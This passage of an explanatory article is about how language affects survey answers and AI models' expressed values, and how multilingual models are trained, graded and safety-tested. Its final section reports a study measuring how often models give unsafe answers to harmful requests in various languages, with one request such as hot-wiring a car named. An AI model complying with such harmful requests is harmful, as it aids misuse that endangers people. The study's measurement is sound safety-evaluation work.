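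Organizers of many large surveys now prefer team translation. Two translators work separately, then discuss their versions with a reviewer who knows the subject, and somebody makes the final decision and records the reasons. A team is more likely than a single translator to notice that *zizhi* sounds political, but it cannot supply a word the language lacks. If the English question asks whether AI is "safe", even the best team in China would still have to choose between *anquan* and a longer phrase. It may be better to change the English and ask separately about accidents and attacks.

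Researchers can also build a scale for several languages from the start. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, developed a questionnaire in English, German and Italian with 1,223 participants. They began with 64 statements about four aspects of transparency that experts distinguish, but people's answers fell into only three groups. But at this stage they kept only the statements that worked well in English, so they could have lost an aspect of transparency that matters more to Italian speakers before asking any Italian speakers about it.

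In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone to answer a question and then explain what they had in mind. This is the most direct way to find out whether a Spaniard who says *nervioso* is afraid of chatbots or annoyed by them. Jungherr and colleagues ran a pretest, but its purpose was to check that the online questionnaire worked. Cognitive interviews are slow, so researchers rarely do more than a few dozen in each country, which is enough to discover a misunderstanding but too few to estimate how common it is.

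### Anchoring vignettes

Even when a question is translated perfectly, people may apply different standards when they answer it. One person may call herself "very worried" if she thinks about AI once a week, while another would say so only if she were losing sleep over it. Researchers can use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, to help correct for this. For example, everyone could read that Ana sometimes wonders whether AI will replace her but has made no plans to change jobs, and then rate how worried Ana is. If people in one country rate Ana at 5 and people in another rate her at 3, someone who rates their own worry at 4 is less worried than Ana if they live in the first country and more worried if they live in the second.

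In a 2004 study, Gary King and colleagues used vignettes to compare how much say people in China and Mexico thought they had in politics. Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher than Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had competitive national elections and China did not. When the researchers measured these ratings against the vignettes, the order reversed.

The correction only works if people understand the vignette in the same way and judge Ana by the standard they apply to themselves. The vignette is easier to translate than "worried" because it describes what Ana thinks and does. But losing a job may be much worse in a country without unemployment benefits, so readers there could reasonably conclude that Ana is more worried.

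### Asking bilingual people

All these methods compare different people, who may disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with language. The political scientists Efrén Pérez and Margit Tavits avoided this problem in *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies* (2017). They interviewed people in Estonia who spoke both Estonian and Russian, choosing the language of each interview at random. The two groups should then have had the same opinions on average, so a difference in their answers could be attributed to the language of the interview.

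Russian speakers have to mark the difference between present and future, while Estonian speakers can use the present tense for both. Pérez and Tavits expected the future to seem closer in Estonian, and people interviewed in Estonian did give more support to policies with long-term benefits. The interview language had no such effect on support for a policy with no obvious connection to time, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because the Russian interviews put people in a more negative mood.

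The same design could test Ipsos's question by asking people who speak both English and Spanish how AI makes them feel, half in each language. If the words alone accounted for the ten-point gap between Britain and Spain, a study with about 380 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The researchers could then ask some participants, in cognitive interviews, what they had meant by "nervous" or *nervioso*.

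Bilingual people are not typical, however. Someone who learned *nervioso* at school as the translation of "nervous" may use the two words more similarly than people who speak only one of the languages, so the experiment could miss a real difference. A difference also would not always mean that the translation was wrong. A woman who reads about AI in English at work and talks about it in Spanish with her parents might remember alarming headlines when asked in English and a useful translation app when asked in Spanish. She would understand both questions, and her different answers could both be honest.

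## Do language models express the same values in every language?

Bilingual people sometimes judge the same moral question differently in their two languages, and language models can too. A model's cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which it gives the same judgement when asked the same question in different languages. An inconsistent model may have learned different values from different languages, but there may be a simpler explanation, such as a bad translation.

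### People in a foreign language

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a heavy man from a bridge onto the track, where his body will stop it. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave this dilemma to 725 people who spoke Spanish and English, one as their native language and the other as a foreign one. Of those who read it in their native language, 18 per cent said they would push the man, compared with 44 per cent of those who read it in the foreign language.

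Native English speakers were more willing to push the man in Spanish (40 per cent) than in English (18 per cent), and native Spanish speakers were more willing in English (47 per cent) than in Spanish (19 per cent). The effect therefore came from using a foreign language rather than from the culture associated with it. Psychologists often describe Spanish-speaking societies as more collectivist than English-speaking ones, but if reading in Spanish had made people put the group first, it would have done so for native speakers of both languages.

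People were not guessing in the foreign language either. In a milder version of the dilemma, they could save the five by switching the trolley to a track with one man on it. About 80 per cent would do so in each language. If people had been guessing in the foreign language, the figure there would have been closer to 50 per cent.

Costa and colleagues think that pushing someone to his death feels less horrifying in a foreign language. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the same pattern of verdicts but rejected this explanation, because the foreign language dulled emotions in both dilemmas but changed the verdicts in only one. They suggest that people have less access to their knowledge of moral and social norms in a foreign language. On either account, English speakers do not acquire Spanish values by reading Spanish, and we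 should be slow to conclude that a model takes on different values when it reads a different language.

Early studies found that models' answers vary with language. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues found that models' ethical reasoning depended on the language of the prompt, and Jin and colleagues found that the way models resolved trolley problems shifted systematically between languages. More recent experiments show more clearly what changes.

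### Agreement with people in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared models' moral judgements with people's in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They have since expanded the study to 13 downloadable models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Three of their four question sets are translations, two from English and one from Chinese. The fourth, UniMoral, contains judgements that people gave in each of the six languages, so translation cannot have distorted it.

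The researchers measured agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 if a model's answers always match the majority of people. These are the results for UniMoral:

| Language | Agreement with people who answered in that language |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models agreed with Hindi speakers far less than with English speakers, which suggests that asking a question in Hindi does not bring out the values of Hindi speakers. On the questions that came from China, the models did slightly better in Russian than in Chinese.

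A low score does not prove that the models have different values from Hindi speakers. The models may have understood Hindi poorly, or the Hindi speakers may have disagreed more among themselves, which would make the majority's answer harder to predict.

The reasons that models gave were more alike across languages than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had one model label the ethical theories behind the explanations given by another, Qwen-3.5-27B. In five of the languages, the most common theory was utilitarianism, which judges an action by its consequences. In Hindi it was deontology, which judges an action by duties and rules. An expert who checked 40 of the explanations mostly agreed with the labels, but the analysis covers only this one model's explanations.

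Farid and colleagues also used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They counted the words linked to each type in the translated questions. Words about care made a model more likely to permit an action in four of the six languages, while words about loyalty made it more likely to do so in Hindi and less likely in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. But they had translated the word list from English, so it could easily miss words that Hindi speakers associate with loyalty.

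UniMoral offers a better test because the people who judged its dilemmas also completed a questionnaire about their own moral concerns. How much they cared about preventing harm did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, neither did any of their other concerns. The models' answers varied with the language but barely reflected the values of its speakers.

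### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model asked a question in Chinese usually reasons in Chinese too, so an ordinary comparison with English changes both the language of the question and the language of the reasoning. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the two by telling models which language to reason in.

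Nine models read 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese set of moral questions. The models judged whether the person telling each story was in the wrong, in all four combinations of English and Chinese.

Suppose that a model judges 100 stories and finds the storyteller in the wrong this many times (the numbers are invented):

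| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 50 | 42 |
| Story in Chinese | 45 | 39 |

An ordinary comparison would contrast 50 with 39 and find that the model is more lenient in Chinese, without showing why. The other two cells make it possible to measure each effect:

- Changing the language of the story lowers the count by 5 if the model reasons in English and by 3 if it reasons in Chinese, an average of 4.
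- Changing the language of the reasoning lowers the count by 8 if the story is in English and by 6 if it is in Chinese, an average of 7.

In the real experiment, changing the language of the story shifted the share of guilty verdicts by 3.5 percentage points on average for the Reddit stories, and changing the language of the reasoning shifted it by 7.2. The shifts for the Chinese stories were almost the same, at 3.3 and 6.9. The effects varied widely between models, as changing the reasoning language moved the verdicts of Baidu's Ernie by more than 20 points, while each change moved those of Anthropic's Claude by less than 3.

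Many changes cancel out in these averages. In the invented example, the number of guilty verdicts falls from 50 to 45 when the story changes from English to Chinese. Perhaps 12 verdicts changed from guilty to innocent and 7 from innocent to guilty, for a total of 19 changes. When the reasoning changes to Chinese, the number falls from 50 to 42, perhaps because 13 verdicts changed to innocent and 5 to guilty. The net shift is larger, but only 18 verdicts changed.

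The real results follow this pattern. On the Reddit stories, changing the language of the story and changing the language of the reasoning reversed similar numbers of verdicts. On the Chinese stories, changing the story's language reversed clearly more verdicts in four of the nine models. The finding that reasoning language matters twice as much therefore applies to a model's overall severity. For someone who asks about a single quarrel, the language of the question is at least as likely as the language of the reasoning to change the answer.

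Li and colleagues also estimated how much each type of moral concern influenced the verdicts. The order of importance was similar in all four combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). They conclude that models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese.

A model's priorities can be stable across languages on average and still seem to change in some cases. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese, which the researchers present as a contrast between equality and loyalty.

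There are two reasons to be cautious about the effect of reasoning language. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, and verdicts tended to be more lenient when the reasoning was shorter, so the models may have been more lenient in Chinese because they considered the stories less thoroughly. Some models, especially Chinese ones, also often ignored the instruction to reason in English. When Li and colleagues kept only the models that usually followed it, the effect of reasoning language on the Chinese stories fell from twice that of story language to 1.6 times.

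The instruction may also have affected the answers. One version told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which encourages it to play a Chinese person as well as write in Chinese. When the researchers asked for answers in Chinese but based on English moral standards, the differences shrank but did not disappear.

Li and colleagues compare their results with the human foreign-language effect. The comparison is loose because four of the nine models come from Chinese companies, and Chinese is hardly a foreign language for those models.

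### Chinese values in six languages

Xu and colleagues tested more directly whether a language brings out the values of its country, using dilemmas they built around China's twelve official social values. A model generated the dilemmas in Chinese from topics in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and graduate students kept the best 14,400. The researchers then translated these into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, for a total of 86,400 items.

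Each dilemma offers one action that upholds the value and one that goes against it. On a test set of 2,400 dilemmas, four models rated how closely the value-upholding action matched the choice they would make. These are the average scores in four of the languages, where higher means stronger support:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
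| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

None of the four models supported the Chinese values most strongly in Chinese. Mistral-7B supported them least in Chinese, by a wide margin. Its developers trained it mainly on English text, so it may have had trouble with the Chinese dilemmas. But that cannot explain why Qwen3-8B, which is good at Chinese, also scored higher in English than in Chinese.

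The format of the question also affected how consistent the results were. When Qwen3-8B had to choose one of the two actions, it chose the value-upholding one 62 or 63 per cent of the time in each of the four languages, but its ratings varied by nearly five points across them.

It is also doubtful that these scores measure specifically Chinese values. The action that goes against the value is supposed to favour short-term or personal gain, so a model could score well just by preferring unselfish conduct.

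### What a changed answer can show

Translation errors cannot fully explain Li and colleagues' result, because a model that reasons about the same English story in two languages reads the same words both times. The pattern also held when the stories were translated with Google Translate instead. UniMoral needed no translation, yet agreement was still lower in Hindi than in English.

Even a correct translation can change a model's answer if the model is sensitive to wording. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics, such as immigration and AI regulation, in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides.

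Language affected this position more than the choice of model did. Of the systematic variation, 62 per cent was related to language and 12 per cent to the model. But systematic variation was a small part of the total, and the other 88 per cent was between passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language. The researchers attribute most of this spread to differences in genre, emphasis and phrasing among the ten requests for these passages.

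They also found that changing the language moved the neutral position by 0.28 units, while swapping near-synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding", moved it by 0.16. Translators often have to choose between near-synonyms, so a fair part of an apparent language effect could come from the translator's word choice. All 11 models also received the same translations, so a slightly slanted phrase in the Thai version could have pushed every model the same way and looked like an effect of Thai itself.

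The values a model expresses can vary even with the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave small models 1,360 everyday dilemmas and worked out which of 301 values each model seemed to prefer, using its choices in short answers and the order of its arguments in long ones. The two sets of preferences were only weakly correlated. Preferences inferred from answers with five arguments also matched poorly with those from answers with ten or twenty.

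The order of arguments may reflect style more than priorities, and these models are old. Still, if a model's values seem to change with the length of its answer in one language, a difference between a long English answer and a short Chinese one is weak evidence of a cultural difference. Researchers should first measure how much the answers change when they reword the question in English, and count a difference between languages only if it is larger than that.

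A model may also reason less well in some languages. *MET* (2026), a study of multilingual moral reasoning, reports that telling a model to reason in the user's language lowered its performance by an average of 2.17 points. Someone who compared only the model's verdicts might mistake a failure to follow a story for a difference in values.

If none of these explanations works, the model may have learned to associate a language with particular attitudes. Chinese text about families could contain more approval of parents' authority than English text does, and a model might reproduce that approval when it continues Chinese text. The model could still have the same concept of authority in both languages, just as two people who disagree about the paternity test can have the same concept of loyalty.

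### Do models share features for values across languages?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular ideas. If the same features are active whenever a model deals with fairness, regardless of the language, that is evidence that the model uses a shared concept of fairness across languages.

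The evidence that models share internal features across languages is clearest for simple ideas. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. The model then put the result into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that two other models often used the same features for grammatical number, gender and tense in many languages.

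These results may not apply to values, because people agree much more about the opposite of "small" than about justice. An earlier study, *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024), did find concepts for seven human values in 16 languages, though they differed depending on how much training text each language had.

*The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies moral concepts in English and Chinese using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a model's internal activity. If a probe trained on English examples of loyalty also recognises loyalty in Chinese, the model must represent it similarly in both languages. Hu and colleagues found that the models' middle layers shared moral representations across the two languages, but they describe the overlap as "shared yet different".

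A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Xu and colleagues have better evidence about what a model uses because they changed its internal activity and measured the effect. They calculated the average difference in activity between value-upholding and value-violating choices in Chinese, then added that difference to the model's activity while it answered in the other five languages. Support for the Chinese values rose in all five.

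The model therefore uses something similar in all six languages, but this may be a general feature for unselfishness rather than twelve separate Chinese values, since the value-violating choices favour personal gain. The researchers could test this by adding the difference for patriotism and checking whether, in every language, it raises support for patriotism more than support for another value, such as equality.

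*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that models also have features that are active mostly in a single language, mainly in their middle and later layers. These features influence which language a model writes in and may have nothing to do with values. But they suggest one way a model could use the same concept in two languages and still reach different verdicts. It might represent the parents' demand for a paternity test in much the same way in English and Chinese, then apply language-specific steps that make the Chinese verdict more forgiving. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that priorities stay stable while severity shifts, but it is only a guess, because the two findings come from different experiments on different models.

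### Why a stereotype is not a survey

When a model's answers shift in the direction people expect, that does not necessarily mean the model has adapted to the user's culture. Farid and colleagues note that the emphasis on duty in the Hindi explanations fits earlier accounts of South Asian morality, but models agreed with native speakers least in Hindi. A model can sound more traditional in Hindi and still give answers that most Hindi speakers would reject.

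The people who write a model's training text are not a representative sample of the people who speak the language. Some of what the model learns about a culture may also come from outsiders. Farid and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for passages that matched its moral explanations. Most of the web pages that matched its Hindi and Arabic explanations were in those languages, but most of the ten that matched most often were in English. Only about 3 per cent of the words in the explanations matched training text exactly, so this method can't show where a particular judgement came from.

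Many languages are also spoken in more than one society. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to predict how people in 90 societies would rate 150 everyday situations, each combining a behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, with a setting. They compared the predictions with ratings from more than 25,000 people. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted differences between societies that were on average less than half as large as the real ones.

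Asking in the local language improved the predictions only modestly. Algerians and Saudis gave different ratings on the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the four models predicted the difference, whether the researchers asked in English or in Arabic. This experiment tested how well models predict people's norms, not which values they express. But a model that cannot predict how Algerians and Saudis differ when given the name of the country will not do so just because the question is in Arabic.

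Other comparisons with surveys give similar results. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the shifts between their 16 languages matched known differences in cultural values no better than chance. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, put questions from two international values surveys to an older model, GPT-4o mini, in the languages of the countries concerned. Its answers varied with the language, but they resembled public opinion most closely in English-speaking and Western European countries. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that matching the language of the prompt to people's nationality brought models' answers only slightly closer to theirs.

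The models may not represent English speakers accurately either. When Eriksson and colleagues asked for ratings without naming a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own predictions for the United States, and the fourth gave answers closer to its predictions for only one other society. But depending on the model, people in 3 to 23 other societies had actually given ratings closer to the model's answers than Americans had.

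## How should models be trained and tested across languages?

A company that offers a chatbot in many languages has to decide how similar its answers should be across them before anyone can test whether it has trained the model well. Suppose one parent asks in English whether they may read their teenage daughter's messages, and another parent asks the same question in Chinese. If the chatbot objects in English and approves in Chinese, the difference could be a fault or what the company wanted.

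### The same behaviour, local behaviour or a fixed core

A company could aim for the same behaviour in every language. Users would know what to expect, a bilingual family could not get a different verdict by switching languages, and testers could treat any difference as a fault. But somebody has to choose that behaviour, and models' answers already match English speakers' judgements much more closely than Hindi speakers' judgements. A company that simply removes the differences between languages may therefore impose English speakers' judgements on everyone.

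It is also unclear what counts as the same behavior in different languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report on a joint test by government AI institutes in ten languages. They note that refusals in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi tended to avoid a flat "no", which would seem impolite. A chatbot that translated its English refusals word for word into Japanese would keep their content but sound ruder.

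The company could instead adapt the chatbot to each community. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026), OpenAI was working with the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the dialect, culture and laws of the United Arab Emirates. Such versions make sense because laws on medicines and defamation differ between countries, and people in Nairobi may not want a Californian company's views on family life. But people in one country also disagree, as the Indonesian dilemmas showed, and the government or company that orders a local version may have its own idea of what the community values.

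Language is a poor guide to which community a user belongs to. More than 85 million people in Hong Kong, mainland China, Malaysia, Canada and elsewhere speak Cantonese natively. In the institutes' test, the Canadian team wrote its prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse. A Cantonese speaker in London, where the copyright lasts until the end of 2035, should get a different answer to the same question.

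A third option is a fixed core of rules with local variation around it. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes such a policy. Some rules apply everywhere, such as a ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance. Local versions of ChatGPT may change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires the company to leave something out, it must tell the user in the answer what kind of information is missing and why.

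This avoids the worst features of the other two options, but the core consists of words, and their meaning can shift too. For example, OpenAI commits to safeguarding "individuals' privacy", a phrase that already treats privacy as belonging to the individual and not to the family. The rule is not really fixed until someone has decided which cases it covers, including the daughter's messages.

*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes issues of "consensus", which have a recognised legal, scientific or ethical standard, from issues of "pluralism", where conclusions depend on people's beliefs. This distinction could help to separate the core from the rest. A good answer on a consensus issue defends the standard, while a good answer on a pluralism issue includes the main viewpoints and respects local laws and feelings.

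The difficult cases are those where people disagree about whether pluralism applies. Chen and colleagues mention that Americans may treat LGBT issues as a matter of individual rights, while many people in Arab countries see violations of a traditional moral code. Someone who believes that these are human rights will not accept that the issue is one of pluralism. A local law may also forbid a viewpoint that a balanced answer would need to include, in which case no answer can be both legal and balanced.

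A fixed core still seems the best of the three options, provided the company defines it with cases as well as words. Variation outside that core should depend on where users are and what they ask for, because the language they write in is weak evidence of either.

### Where meaning can shift in training

Whichever option the company chooses, the meaning can change unintentionally at several stages. A model first learns from a large collection of text, and the mix of languages in it affects how well the model understands each one. In an example from Malawi in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026), a pregnant woman says that her waters have broken, and a model with too little local data could translate this as "thrown away water". E. M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the data-sharing platform Mozilla Data Collective, told Pollard that the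 internet "is not a representative space".

The coalition has 60 members, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) sets out the coalition's aim of enabling these people to use AI in their own language and voice. Better data should prevent mistakes like the Malawian one, but it will not settle how the model should answer when speakers of the language disagree.

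Developers then train the model on people's preferences. Typically, a rater compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and the model learns to produce answers like it. A developer who has few Thai raters could translate English comparisons into Thai. Suppose a rater preferred one answer because it warned a patient more clearly, but the translator softened the warning. The label would still favour that answer, even though its warning was no longer clearer. Even with a perfect translation, the model would learn what English speakers prefer and express it in Thai. This suits a developer who wants the same behaviour everywhere, but one who wants the model to follow local preferences needs local raters.

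The raters' instructions can also cause problems. A Chinese rater asked to choose the answer with more *anquan* may consider hackers as well as accidents, while an English-speaking colleague asked about "safety" considers only accidents. Instructions can also fail to cover differences between languages, such as how they phrase refusals. Some of the Cantonese answers in the institutes' test described a legal alternative or advised the user against the plan without refusing outright, and a rater looking for "I can't help with that" could overlook them.

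Many developers also write down principles for the model to follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. If a developer uses only the English text in training, the English concepts will apply to every user. If the developer translates the text, a word like "fair" may take on a narrower or broader meaning. Either choice is defensible, but native speakers should check the result on concrete cases.

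### Can a model grade answers in every language?

Few companies can pay people to read millions of answers, so they often use a second model to grade answers in training and testing. If the grader works poorly in a language, it can reward bad answers in training or give a good model low test scores.

In the institutes' test, the grader's verdicts differed from those of human annotators by 18.9 per cent in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, the difference was at most 5 per cent. In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the grader accepted it because of the warning. The human verdicts were imperfect too, since most languages had only a few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

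Chen and colleagues examined graders more thoroughly. They collected questions on public issues from websites in 14 languages, along with answers written by people or models. Two native speakers judged whether each answer was acceptable, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then asked ten leading models to judge 4,750 of these question-answer pairs, first with only a definition of what was acceptable and then with a checklist based on the human annotators' rules.

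The checklist raised the models' accuracy from 69–76 per cent to 74–83 per cent, but it also changed the kind of mistake they made. GPT-5.2 recognised 92 per cent of the acceptable answers and 58 per cent of the unacceptable ones when given only the definition, compared with 37 and 95 per cent when given the checklist. An answer had to pass all seven checks that applied to it, so small errors added up. If a grader wrongly fails a good answer 10 per cent of the time on each check, and the errors are independent, the answer passes all seven 48 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>7</sup>).

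GPT-5.2 was 26 points more accurate in Spanish than in Chinese when given the definition, but 11 points more accurate in Chinese when given the checklist. The checklist may not have improved the model's Chinese, because a strict grader will do better in any language where more of the answers are unacceptable. Either way, a developer shouldn't conclude that a grader is weak in a language after trying only one set of instructions.

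### Adjusting values after training

Developers can also adjust a model's values without retraining it. Xu and colleagues changed models' internal activity to strengthen support for China's official social values. They intervened only in the layers where that activity differed most between choices that upheld the values and choices that violated them. To avoid disturbing unrelated answers, they intervened only when the activity already pointed far enough in the right direction.

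The models' support for the values rose in every combination of model and language that they report, by these numbers of points:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +5.6 | +3.2 | +6.0 | +6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +2.4 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.5 | +4.1 | +5.5 | +18.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +19.9 | +3.5 | +10.2 | +1.8 |

Llama gained most in Russian and Mistral in Chinese, the languages where each had started lowest. The gains also varied by value. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between two actions, steering raised its support for the rule of law by 16 points in Chinese and 29 in Japanese, but left its support for freedom in Chinese almost unchanged. The method barely affected Qwen3-8B's scores on three tests of general knowledge.

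Adjustments calculated only from Chinese dilemmas also worked in the other five languages. Xu and colleagues cautiously describe this as partial sharing. It would help a developer who wants a fixed core, because an adjustment in one language would help in the others, but it would make local variation harder. A developer who wanted more emphasis on patriotism for users in China might also get it in Spanish, unless the adjustment was active only in the Chinese service.

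### Translated and natively authored tests

Testers can translate a set of questions from one language or ask native speakers to write new ones. Translation is cheaper and gives every language the same questions, so the scores seem easy to compare. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translations from English versions of 699 prompts.

A translated question can be grammatical but still odd. One Telugu question was whether a man with a Japanese name, living in Yokohama, was somebody's biological parent. It was meant to test whether the model would protect a private person's family details. The answer didn't show this, because it was an incoherent biography of a film star, partly in English. A Telugu author would probably have chosen a Telugu name and a town in India. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is not enough and that names, places and literary references may need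 to change.

Natively authored questions avoid this problem but are harder to compare across languages. If a model does worse on questions written in Telugu than on questions written in English, the Telugu questions may be harder. The same applies to Chen and colleagues' questions, which came from different websites in each language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) says that no existing safety test is at once natively authored, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous questions.

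A developer therefore needs both translated questions and questions written natively in each language. Translated questions are better for checking a core of answers that should be the same everywhere, while native ones are better for finding local problems that an English-speaking author would not have thought of. It also helps to translate in both directions, as Li and colleagues did with their American and Chinese stories, because a model that does better on the originals in both languages probably has trouble with translated text.

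Testers should also record which language a model reasons in. Two of the models Li and colleagues tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to. A good score on Chinese questions could therefore come from reasoning in English, and might change if a later version reasoned in Chinese.

### Measuring why refusals differ

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University published a study of why models refuse harmful requests more reliably in some languages than in others. They used 315 requests in English and nine other languages, from Chinese and Italian to Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from five companies, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, giving about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers. On a sample, it agreed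 with one human grader 93 per cent of the time and with another 97 per cent.

A plain failure rate would mix several causes together. A model might fail in Swahili because it is bad at refusing in general, because it is weak in Swahili, because all models are, or because one request came out strangely in translation. The researchers estimated these separately, using a formula for the probability that model *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L*:

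*P*(safe) = σ(α<sub>*i*</sub> [(θ<sub>*j*</sub> + δ<sub>*jL*</sub>) − (β<sub>*i*</sub> + γ<sub>*L*</sub> + τ<sub>*iL*</sub>)])

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ<sub>*j*</sub> | How safely the model responds in general |
| δ<sub>*jL*</sub> | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
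| β<sub>*i*</sub> | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ<sub>*L*</sub> | How much harder the language is for all models |
| τ<sub>*iL*</sub> | How much harder this request is in this language, beyond everything above |
| α<sub>*i*</sub> | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. For a worked example, take the study's average for α (2.72), its average for δ outside English (−0.26) and its typical size for τ (0.46). Suppose also that θ is 1, β is 0.2 and γ is 0.1, which are invented values. The probability of a safe response then falls in steps:

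- In English, it is σ(2.72 × (1 − 0.2)) = σ(2.18), or 90 per cent.
- The model's own weakness in the other language lowers it to σ(2.72 × (0.74 − 0.2)) = σ(1.47), or 81 per cent.
- The general difficulty of the language lowers it to σ(2.72 × (0.74 − 0.3)) = σ(1.20), or 77 per cent.
- The gap for this particular request lowers it to σ(2.72 × (0.74 − 0.76)) = σ(−0.05), or 49 per cent.

Most of the fall from 90 to 49 per cent comes from one request, which somebody should read before doing anything else. A tester who saw only the overall fall might decide that the model needed more training in the language. The gap τ is a case of differential item functioning and, as in surveys, it misses an error shared by every item. If all the translations into a language were slightly too mild, the effect would appear in γ, as though the language itself were easier.

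In the study, 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English. These were all 16 of Grok's configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Configurations of the same model are very similar, so counting the underlying models is more informative. Six of the 16 models did worst in English. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22 per cent of the requests in English and 12 per cent in Bengali. It rarely failed to understand the requests, so confusion doesn't explain the difference.

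Nobody knows why this happens. English speakers wrote the original requests, which may make them clearer in English, but no GPT or Gemini configurations did worst in English on the same requests. On a second set of questions, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, including eight versions of GPT and eight fewer versions of Grok than on the first set. The pattern therefore depends on the questions as well as the model. Several companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

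Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, but a few very bad translations can ruin individual questions without affecting the overall pattern much. There were six severe mistranslations among the 50 largest gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", so a model could have failed the test by giving harmless advice about a cold engine. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11 per cent of the 945 translations they rated.

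Other gaps may come from differences between cultures. The native speakers looked at 30 requests with perfect translations and very large gaps. They thought 12 involved an unfamiliar concept, such as an American Social Security number, or seemed less threatening in the other culture, which leaves 18 without such an explanation. The list of problem requests also depends on using English as the point of comparison. When the researchers used other languages instead, any two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared only about 55 requests on average. Such a list is a good guide to which requests a native speaker should check first, but it does not show what caused the gaps.

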